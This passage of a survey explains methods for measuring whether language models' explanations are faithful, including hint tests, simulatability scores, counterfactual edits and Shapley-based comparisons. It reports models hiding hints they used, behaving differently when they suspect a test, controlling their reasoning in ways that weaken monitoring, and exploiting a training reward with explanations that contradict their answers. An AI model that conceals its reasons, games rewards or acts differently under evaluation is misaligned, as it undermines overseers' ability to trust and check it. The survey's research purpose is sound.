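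Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. In one, the user gives an opinion. In another, the conversation already contains an answer that appears to be the model's own. A third adds a snippet of code that seems to reveal how a program will grade the question. The "unauthorized access" hint tells the model that it has broken into a system, gives it the answer, and leaves it to decide whether to use the answer.

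Hints have an advantage over random words because the tester knows which answer a hint favours. A model that was merely unstable would also switch to options that the hint didn't favour. Chen and colleagues use those switches to estimate how many changes of answer happened by chance, and adjust the score accordingly. But like the original counterfactual test, the hint test only examines cases where the insertion changed the model's answer, a limitation that Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. A model that mentioned every hint, including those it ignored, would therefore get a perfect score.

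Models acknowledge some kinds of hint much more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a Sonnet judge to measure how often models acknowledged the hints they had followed. The rate was 35.5 per cent for consistency hints (the model's own earlier answer), 53.9 per cent for the user's opinion, 77.7 per cent for leaked grading code and 79.4 per cent for the "unauthorized access" hint. These results didn't match the study's prediction that models would acknowledge subtle hints, such as the grading code, less often than overt ones, such as the user's opinion. The rates also depend on the judge, as Young's comparison of classifiers showed.

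### When models ignore the hint

The hint test works only if models follow hints. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 10 of 500 questions, there are 10 explanations to judge, and one misjudgement changes the score by 10 percentage points.

Anthropic considered this a serious problem by September 2025. It wrote in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". It explained that its best earlier tests, including those of Chen and colleagues, relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models. Anthropic still expected the model's reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety. Its staff had reviewed transcripts from late in training and some from automated audits, and found no reasoning that was clearly misleading about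 what the model did next. Such reviews provide weaker evidence than a hint test because the reader has no planted cause to look for.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that recent models no longer use hints. Its author tested ten Claude models and twenty others with an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. All thirty sometimes followed hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones in Chen and colleagues' paper, but far more often than Anthropic's system cards implied. The author credits Fabien Roger of Anthropic with spotting the mistake in the cards.

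The hints that influence models have changed, though. A user's wrong opinion hardly affected Sonnet 4.5, but leaked grading code affected it more than any other hint. The model also followed 24 per cent of the wrong hints in which a black square marked the suggested option. Hint tests can therefore still be useful for a model that resists flattery, but testers may need different hints for different generations of models.

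Correct hints are harder to use. They count only when the model got the question wrong without help, which left most Claude models with 14 to 63 cases on one set of questions. A model may also solve the question properly on its second attempt, and then it has no reliance on the hint to acknowledge. In the LessWrong study, models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of about 34 percentage points. Removing questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points, so part of the apparent unfaithfulness was probably the model working out the answer.

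Many newer models, including all the GPT and Gemini models in the study, show only a summary of their reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them in the summaries the judge saw, but those summaries may have left out acknowledgements made in the full reasoning. The results also depended on the judge. Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Only the older judge's result was close to the one Chen and colleagues had published.

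By late 2026, Anthropic's published tests had shifted towards related questions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists a section on chain-of-thought controllability but none on reasoning faithfulness, which the Sonnet 4.5 card had. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

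*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), reports that the later card for Mythos 5.2 describes measurements inside the model. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, these measurements suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The finding matters for hint tests, though it doesn't come from them, because a leaked answer key looks like something a tester would plant. A model that suspects this may not respond as it would to a real leak.

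### Random outputs, small changes and unnatural inputs

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to testing language models by changing the input and comparing the outputs. Models can give different answers to the same input, so a changed decision may be due to chance. Models also react to trivial changes of wording or punctuation. Unnatural inputs can trigger unusual behaviour, such as a refusal, or contain patterns that a model could exploit to pass the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore reject the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified.

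Randomness is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Siegel and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the variation between runs. The alternative is to run the model many times. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a score called faithful@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k explanations acknowledges the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a small Gemma model scored almost 0.9 with 16 explanations, while two other models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a black square or an answer hidden in metadata, extra runs made little difference.

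These results help distinguish hints that a model sometimes omits from hints it almost never mentions. But a model can score high over many runs even if it rarely acknowledges the hint. A model that did so in only 13 per cent of runs would have about a 0.9 chance of doing so at least once in 16, yet someone who read a single explanation would usually see no mention of the hint.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with. In one example from Siegel and colleagues, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the large Qwen model must judge whether the text implies that he is outdoors. Given the original text, it assigns "neutral" a probability of 99.8 per cent. When the text describes the building as "greyish", it assigns "entailment" 93.8 per cent. It then explains that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but this applies equally to the original text.

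Siegel and colleagues count this explanation as unfaithful because it doesn't indicate that "greyish" had such a large effect. That is fair, but it is hard to imagine a good explanation. "Because the building is greyish" would name the cause without making the decision any more understandable, and the model may simply have been unstable. Graded scores such as CCT give little weight to a small shift that flips the decision, but they don't help here because the shift was enormous. Hint tests are better at accounting for instability because they can compare switches to the hinted option with switches to the others.

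To avoid unnatural sentences, researchers usually have a language model rate the insertions and keep the most natural ones. Siegel and colleagues kept the best 20 per cent in 2024. The following year they read a sample, found that many insertions were still highly unnatural, and kept only the best 5 per cent. Such filters still let strange phrases through. Cheah and colleagues' examples include someone "smilingly doing a shoot" and directions given in a "tutorially organized fashion". Natural counterfactual inputs avoid the problem by replacing the whole case with another realistic one.

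Repeated runs, graded scores and natural inputs all make it clearer what changed the decision. But researchers can check whether a higher score means a more faithful explanation only when they know the correct explanation, as with models whose facts they have edited.

### Training models to score better

A score that a program can compute can also serve as a training target. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, first needed good explanations for a model to imitate. They hid each word of an input in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. In "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the most influential word might be "hate". They then used that word to write explanations in three styles: one names the word, another repeats the sentence with the word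 blanked out, and the third replaces the word to reverse the answer, as in "I love waking up early".

Doi and colleagues call these explanations pseudo-faithful because they are more likely to be faithful than the model's own, but not guaranteed to be. When the researchers edited a set of tweets as the explanations indicated, the model changed its answer in only 30 to 44 per cent of cases. Training on the explanations still helped in most settings. For the larger of two Tulu 2 models, the share of explanations that passed this test on the tweets rose from 14 to 26 per cent when the model named a word, and from 30 to 60 per cent when it replaced one. A few scores fell, including the same model's success rate for word replacements on premise-and-hypothesis questions, which dropped from 24 to 19 per cent.

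Training in one style also improved the other two, and some gains carried over to new tasks and to explanations that used several words. These results are encouraging, but the tests for the three styles are closely related, since each checks whether changing the words the model picked out changes its answer. A model could get better at finding those words without getting better at giving its reasons in free text.

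Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models directly on free-text explanations. In this method, a model tries many outputs and a program rewards the good ones. An explanation earned 1 point if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the training data had changed the decision, so a model that always or never mentioned them would average half a point. The researchers trained separate models on random words and on user hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table shows the models' Phi-CCT scores on held-out questions from the training datasets and on two datasets not used in training.

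| Insertion and model | Training datasets, before → after | New datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random words, Qwen3 8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| User hints, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| User hints, Qwen3 8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The improvement on hints carried over to new datasets, especially for Qwen, while the improvement on random words almost vanished. Hints may have carried over better because they all come from a short list of templates, which makes them easy to recognise in any dataset.

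Training transferred even less between random words and hints. Cheah and colleagues highlight a score of 0.178 for Llama, which their text says came from training on random words and testing on hints, but their results table lists it for training on hints and testing on random words. In the table, the Llama model trained on random words scored only 0.057 on hints, compared with 0.038 before training.

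Part of the improvement may come from changes in the model's decisions rather than better explanations. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's decisions, and they didn't update the record as the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's decisions may have come to match the old record more closely, which would raise the score.

They also trained the models to predict, with a yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation for Qwen's predictions on random words rose from 0.24 to 0.55. But when asked to explain themselves, models with this training still failed to mention the influential words, and often wrote that the word hadn't affected the decision.

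The researchers checked whether the models trained with rewards had learned to exploit the reward, looking at how long their explanations were and how much of the prompt they copied. The explanations had become shorter but didn't copy more of the prompt. Neither check would catch an explanation that mentions the added word without giving it as a reason. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions. When the program added "tutorially" to one of the options, the model switched to a different option, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, one model explained this answer by saying that Remy would continue without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer, but it earned the full reward because it contains the added word.

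## Using the explanation to predict the model's other decisions

A tester who adds a word or a hint knows what to look for in the explanation, but can check only that one cause. A more general test is whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions, as it should if it describes how the model decides. Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can make these predictions. In an automatic test, the observer is another language model.

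This changes the problem of claim extraction, because nobody has to decide how large a contribution must be to count as a reason, or what an omission implies. Suppose the bank's model refuses a woman whose repayments come to 45 per cent of her income and explains, "Her debts were too high for her income." The tester gives a predictor this explanation and the file of another applicant, who differs only in having repayments of 20 per cent. The predictor guesses that the model will lend, and a program compares the guess with the model's decision. The explanation "Refused as a financial risk" scores badly without any special rule, because it doesn't help the predictor guess what the model will decide. The disadvantage is that the score depends partly on how well the predictor reads.

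### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, the predictor guesses the decision that the explanation is about. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, pointed out that a predictor can succeed at this without learning anything about the model's reasons. It may guess the decision from the input alone, or the explanation may restate the decision, which the researchers called leakage. They trained small T5 models to answer and explain common-sense questions and premise-and-hypothesis questions, and used another T5 model as the predictor. Using this predictor, they estimated that even explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85 per cent of the time on the common-sense questions and 97 per cent on the others.

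Their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), corrects for both problems. A program compares the predictor's success with and without each explanation. It then separates the explanations that leak, meaning that the predictor can name the decision from the explanation alone, from those that don't, and gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average gain from leaking explanations + average gain from other explanations)

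Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak. In those 90 cases, the explanations raise the number of correct guesses from 60 to 87, a gain of 30 percentage points. In the other 10 cases, correct guesses fall from 6 to 5, a loss of 10 points. The overall gain is 26 points, but the LAS is only 10.

The correction made a large difference. Given one T5 model's explanations, the predictor correctly guessed 93.7 per cent of the model's decisions on the premise-and-hypothesis questions, but the explanations' LAS was −15.8 because those that didn't leak tended to mislead the predictor. On the same questions, human explanations scored 4.3 and the best model's scored 6.7.

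Three of the researchers also did the predictor's task themselves on 600 cases. Their results matched T5's moderately well on leakage (a rank correlation of 0.53) and less well on how much each explanation helped (0.29). Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations depended most on whether the explanation gave away the answer, and didn't favour explanations with a high LAS.

### Predicting answers to related questions

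Leakage is much less of a problem when the predictor has to guess the model's answer to a different question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) took this approach. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers measured precision, the share of related questions on which the model's answer matches the one its explanation implies. They excluded questions for which the explanation implies no answer.

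In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that it isn't hard to find pork belly there. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4. When the researchers made a model argue for answers it had rejected, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so the test can detect bad explanations. Precision was almost uncorrelated with people's plausibility ratings (0.01).

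Human readers worked out what the StrategyQA explanations implied, but GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, so a program could run the whole test.

A related question can also test something other than the explanation. Chen and colleagues used worked examples to show a language model how to write such questions. In one, a model reasons that a bee hummingbird couldn't balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram. The related question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The expected answer is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram. The explanation doesn't mention dollar bills, so the predictor needs outside knowledge. If the model that gave the explanation had the wrong weight for a dollar bill, it might answer no, and an accurate explanation would get a lower score.

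Chen and colleagues recognised this problem. They told readers to follow the explanation where it was relevant and to use their own knowledge elsewhere, since finding out what the model believed about every question would take too long. They also measured accuracy only with the explanation, and some answers may have been easy to guess without it.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* addresses both problems by using similar cases from real data and measuring how much the explanation improves the predictions. The test has four steps:

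1. The model being tested receives a case, such as a patient's record, and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. A program selects similar cases.
3. A predictor guesses the model's answer to a similar case, first knowing only the original case and answer, and then with the explanation as well.
4. The model answers the similar case, and the program checks both guesses.

The score is called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

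NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, which means they have removed 30 per cent of the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 means the predictor makes no errors with the explanations, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they mislead the predictor more often than they help.

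Six of the seven datasets contain records about people, and the task is to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee will leave, or whether a bank customer will open a deposit account. The similar cases are other records in the same dataset that differ in at most two features. This keeps them realistic, whereas an earlier method that changed one feature at a time produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. It also means the predictor rarely needs new facts, such as the weight of a dollar bill. The seventh contains computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars, and each pair varies the numbers of different kinds of people involved.

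The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset, or 7,000 in all, and averaged the results over five predictors. Each model had to explain its answer in prose and list the most important factors, and the predictors saw both. The scores therefore don't measure how well the predictors would have done with the prose alone.

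Explanations from all 18 models helped, with NSGs ranging from 11 to 37 per cent. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Cases in which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
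| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models did not consistently do better. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, scored highest. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the chain of thought did, perhaps because the chain of thought was about five times as long and didn't single out the important factors.

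The last column of the table shows the share of explanations that the researchers call highly misleading, which ranged from about 6 to 15 per cent across the models they report. They count an explanation whenever all five predictors guessed wrongly with it, even if they would also have guessed wrongly without it, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

Other explanations are misleading. In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. The men died in both versions, which suggests that gender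 affected the choice, but neither explanation gave it as a reason. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected the results.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features differed, the test can't show which changed the answer.

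Overall, the researchers found little sign that the models' explanations hid social bias. On the income questions, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the similar case differed in race, sex or age, but they were more likely to mislead when it differed in education. The researchers suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

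### Swapping in another model's explanation

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation of an answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If a model's explanations contain information that only that model can provide, they should help the predictor more than the replacements do.

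One example concerns an employee in an entry-level sales job with low pay, a bachelor's degree and less than three years at the company. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasised that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In the similar case, the employee had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's answer correctly when they had that model's explanation, and wrongly when they had the other model's.

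Such clear differences were unusual. The table shows the average NSG for the three strongest models in each family:

| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

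The advantage is statistically significant in every family and is evidence that a model has some knowledge of its own decision-making that other models lack. Part of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own chain of thought. But the Gemma models, which don't produce a separate chain of thought, still had an advantage, as did GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off.

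Still, between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain remained after the swap. The explanations could still be mostly accurate, because models trained on similar text may judge heart disease or income in much the same way, and an accurate description of one would then be fairly accurate for another. But a generic account of how a sensible person would judge the case could produce the same gain, and such an account is plausible whether or not it is faithful. The NSG can't distinguish between these possibilities. An NSG of 35 per cent therefore shows that the explanations are useful for prediction, but only a few percentage points of it can be credited to the model's access to its own decision process.

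Some of the gain also came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they wrongly expected the model's answer to change in 17–39 per cent of the cases where it stayed the same, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to 12–20 per cent. An explanation might reduce these errors just by giving several reasons for the original answer, which would make a small change in the case seem less important.

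The choice of predictor also affects the score. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were the best predictors without explanations and gained the least from them. Their accuracy figures, which come from a smaller sample, imply an NSG of about 23 or 24 per cent, compared with 33 to 36 per cent for the other three predictors. The predictors mostly agreed on how the 18 models ranked, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single figure.

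Accurate predictions don't guarantee that an explanation is faithful, although *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls explanations with an NSG of 1 perfectly faithful. For example, if a program tests whether a number is even by dividing it by two, the explanation "I look at the last digit" would let a predictor guess every answer correctly, but it would be false.

A faithful explanation can also lead to wrong predictions. The bank's model might refuse a woman a loan because of her debts, when her two missed payments would also have been enough for it to refuse her. A predictor told only about the debts would wrongly expect the model to approve the loan if her debt repayments were lower.

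### Randomness, averages and the range of tasks

Even a perfect explanation can't make a model fully predictable if the model gives different answers to the same question. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers ran two models many times and calculated the score of an imaginary predictor that always knew each model's most common answer. This predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

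A faithful explanation of a random choice would say that the choice was random, but the test can't reward this. In a dilemma where both options killed five people, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked one "arbitrarily". To check this claim, a tester would have to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers varied.

The NSG is also an average, so it is a poor guide to any one explanation. The score varies widely between tasks, from 42.8 per cent on the diabetes questions to 6.0 per cent on the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas, so its explanations there made predictions worse. A model's stated confidence gives a rough idea of which explanations to trust. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when that confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low.

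All the main results come from decisions with two possible answers, mostly about records with a fixed list of features. The researchers also tried questions about social stereotypes written in ordinary prose, for which a language model created the similar cases. The NSG was 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. It isn't clear whether the prose or the subject made these scores low, since the dilemmas also scored poorly. Nobody has settled how to apply the NSG to open-ended writing, where many outputs could fit the same explanation.

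The experiments date from January 2026, and newer models have replaced the commercial ones tested. Later work uses the method in other ways. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares models' own explanations with attributions put into words. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses it to train a model's written reasoning. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training models on how well an outside predictor can use their explanations. Its example of an easily tested explanation is a model's claim that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". Such training could make explanations more accurate, but it could also change a model's behaviour to fit its explanations.

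### People as predictors

Hong and Roth (2026) compared automatic predictors with people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using StrategyQA and older models. They created related questions in seven ways. Some used language models, as in Chen and colleagues' study, and others applied fixed rules, such as replacing a key term or changing "all" to "some".

When a language model made the predictions, the explanations seemed very helpful, raising accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker predictor and about 15 for a stronger one. These predictors could decline to guess, so part of the improvement may have come from guessing more often.

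The 28 participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or roughly 15 more correct answers out of 700, which is an NSG of about 5 per cent. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct guess to a wrong one because of a convincing detail in the explanation. The language model's guesses on these questions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, while two random guessers would agree about half the time.

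The results also depended on how the researchers created the related questions. People's accuracy rose by 6 percentage points on questions with added background facts but fell by 2 points on those written by GPT-3.5. These differences are uncertain because there were only 100 answers for each type. The automatic predictors' results also varied by question type, and the types with the largest gains for the weaker predictor didn't always have the largest gains for the stronger one. A score of this kind is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the questions used.

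The gap between people and language models shows that we can't use an automatic score to judge how much an explanation will help a human reader. The gap isn't direct evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, since an explanation can contain information that people fail to use. Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations are faithful, either.

### Asking a model what would change its decision

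A tester can also ask the model to predict its own behaviour. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had models edit an input so that their own answer would change. A program then gave the edited input to the same model in a new session and checked whether the answer changed. The reference standard is the model's behaviour, and the test needs hardly any claim extraction because the explanation is itself an input. The results depended on the model and task. When models judged whether a text was positive or negative, this kind of explanation was the most faithful for Llama 2, while Mistral was more faithful when naming important words and Falcon 40B when removing them.

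In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked explanations using two faithfulness measures, including Madsen and colleagues'. They found that such measures can disagree substantially about which explanations are most faithful.

Passing Madsen and colleagues' check shows self-consistency, meaning that a model's description of its behaviour matches how it behaves. The check can be very easy to pass. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with no missed payments because her repayments are 45 per cent of her income. The explanation "You would have got the loan with no debts at all" would pass because it is true, even though it doesn't show that 40 per cent would have been low enough. A more specific explanation, "You would have got the loan if your repayments had been 43 per cent", is false.

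Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both kinds of failure. They built small datasets with two to four features, such as a person's age and education, and included every possible combination of values. By running a model on all the combinations, they could find the smallest change that would reverse each decision. A suggested change is valid if it reverses the decision, and its excess distance shows how far it overshoots:

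excess distance = size of the suggested change − size of the smallest change that works

The distance is scaled so that 1 is the greatest difference between any two cases in the dataset. In the loan example, removing all debt overshoots by 40 percentage points of income.

When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the decision, models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but it overshot by 16 per cent of the full range on income, 42 per cent on house prices and 50 per cent on heart disease. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46 per cent of cases.

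When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, models tended to make changes that were too small. On the income questions, the average share of valid suggestions fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all seven models and three datasets, models found the exact smallest change in 15 per cent of cases, up from 3 per cent without that instruction, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any dataset.

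These results are compatible with the positive findings on prediction. An explanation can help a predictor by showing which features matter and in which direction, even if the model can't identify where its decision would change. The models in this study were also older than most of those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simpler causes of the failures. Unstable decisions weren't the main cause, since 91 per cent of the changes that failed for Llama 3.3 70B on the income questions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Difficulty measuring distances couldn't explain the failures either, at least for the reasoning models, since o3 always picked the closest of four cases in a separate test.

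The reasoning of a DeepSeek-R1 model suggests another cause. In the 30 transcripts the researchers read, it compared the sizes of different changes correctly but never addressed whether a change would reverse its own decision. It often wrote as if it were explaining another model. Telling it to predict its own answer to each candidate change raised the share of valid suggestions only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. Mayne and colleagues think models may need training to predict what they would do in a separate conversation, because standard training doesn't reward this.

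## Comparing what moved the decision with what the explanation says moved it

Most explanations name the things that mattered, as in "refused for high debt despite good income", and rarely state what change would reverse the decision. If a white-box model made the decision, a program can compare the explanation with each feature's known contribution. For a large language model, the program has to estimate how much each part of the input influenced the decision and how much the explanation relies on each part, then measure how well the two sets of estimates agree.

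Two research teams have made this comparison in very different ways. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, measured which input words led the model to write its explanation. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had another language model read the explanation and list the factors it cites.

### Shapley values

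Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values, which divide an outcome among the things that jointly produced it. Suppose a loan application consists of the words "never missed payments", and the bank's model answers "lend". A program reruns the model with different words hidden and records the probability of "lend" each time. The probability is 85 per cent when the whole phrase is visible, 10 per cent when only "missed payments" is visible, 40 per cent when only "missed" is visible, and 70 per cent in every other case, including when all the words are hidden.

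The effect of "never" depends on which words are already visible. It makes no difference on its own, but adding it to "missed payments" raises the probability by 75 percentage points. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the words could appear:

| Order of appearance | Effect of "never" | Effect of "missed" | Effect of "payments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, missed, payments | 0 | 0 | +15 |
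| never, payments, missed | 0 | +15 | 0 |
| missed, never, payments | +30 | −30 | +15 |
| missed, payments, never | +75 | −30 | −30 |
| payments, never, missed | 0 | +15 | 0 |
| payments, missed, never | +75 | −60 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +30 | −15 | 0 |

The three values add up to +15, the difference between the probability with all the words visible and the probability with none. Shapley values always add up this way, which makes them easy to interpret. But each value is an average, so it can hide opposing effects. "Payments" has a value of 0 here because it helps the applicant in some orders and hurts her in another.

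Each extra word doubles the number of combinations, so an exact calculation is impossible for an ordinary text. Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of combinations. For a 100-word input, they would run the model on 201 combinations out of more than 10³⁰.

### Comparing the answer with the explanation

To compare the two sets of values, CC-SHAP puts them on a common scale by dividing each value by the sum of the absolute values. For the loan answer, this gives +0.67 for "never", −0.33 for "missed" and 0 for "payments". CC-SHAP then repeats the calculation for every word of the explanation, because the model also generates these one at a time, and averages the results for each input word.

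The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the averages for the explanation were +0.6, −0.2 and +0.2, the score would be 0.94. If they were +0.1, +0.2 and +0.7, it would be 0, because the explanation would depend mostly on a word that had no net effect on the answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on 100 examples from each of five tasks. They used e-SNLI, ComVE and three sets of reasoning puzzles, which cover cause and effect, ambiguous pronouns and the order of five objects. Ten of the models were base and chat versions of the same five systems. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions. These are the average scores on e-SNLI when the models answered first and explained afterwards:

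| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the base versions, but the Falcon models showed no clear pattern. The researchers found no relationship between a model's size and its score.

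All the scores are close to zero. Across the five tasks, the averages for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.27 to 0.26. Nobody knows what a faithful explanation would score, so these low scores don't show that the explanations are unfaithful. GPT-2, the weakest model, had the highest average in the study, 0.35, when it reasoned before answering the ComVE questions, but it got 49 per cent of them right, and guessing would get 50 per cent. Researchers can check whether CC-SHAP scores faithful explanations above unfaithful ones only by using models whose facts they have edited.

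The method takes about four minutes per example, while a hint test needs only two model runs. It also requires the probabilities of individual words, which rules out many commercial models. But it needs no specially edited inputs, and its scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the experiment on ComVE. They explain that the input words contributed almost the same amount each time, even when the model worded its explanation differently. That makes the score reliable, but it suggests that the score depends little on what the explanation says.

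Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, applied CC-SHAP to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters to test whether explanations get worse when developers store a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Using CC-SHAP and a hint test, they found that faithfulness fell by at most 3.9 per cent on average. They call both tests measures of faithfulness, although Parcalabescu and Frank say that neither is.

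### Changing one concept at a time

Matton and colleagues work with concepts, such as a candidate's age, because explanations usually refer to concepts rather than individual words. In their example, two applicants compete for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, who was now the 54-year-old, in 70 per cent. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

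Their method automates this kind of comparison:

1. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and sorts them into categories such as behaviour and identity.
2. It writes new versions of the question, each with one concept removed or replaced.
3. The model being tested answers and explains every version 50 times.
4. A statistical model estimates how much each concept affected the answers.
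5. GPT-4o reads the explanations of the original question and records which concepts they present as reasons.

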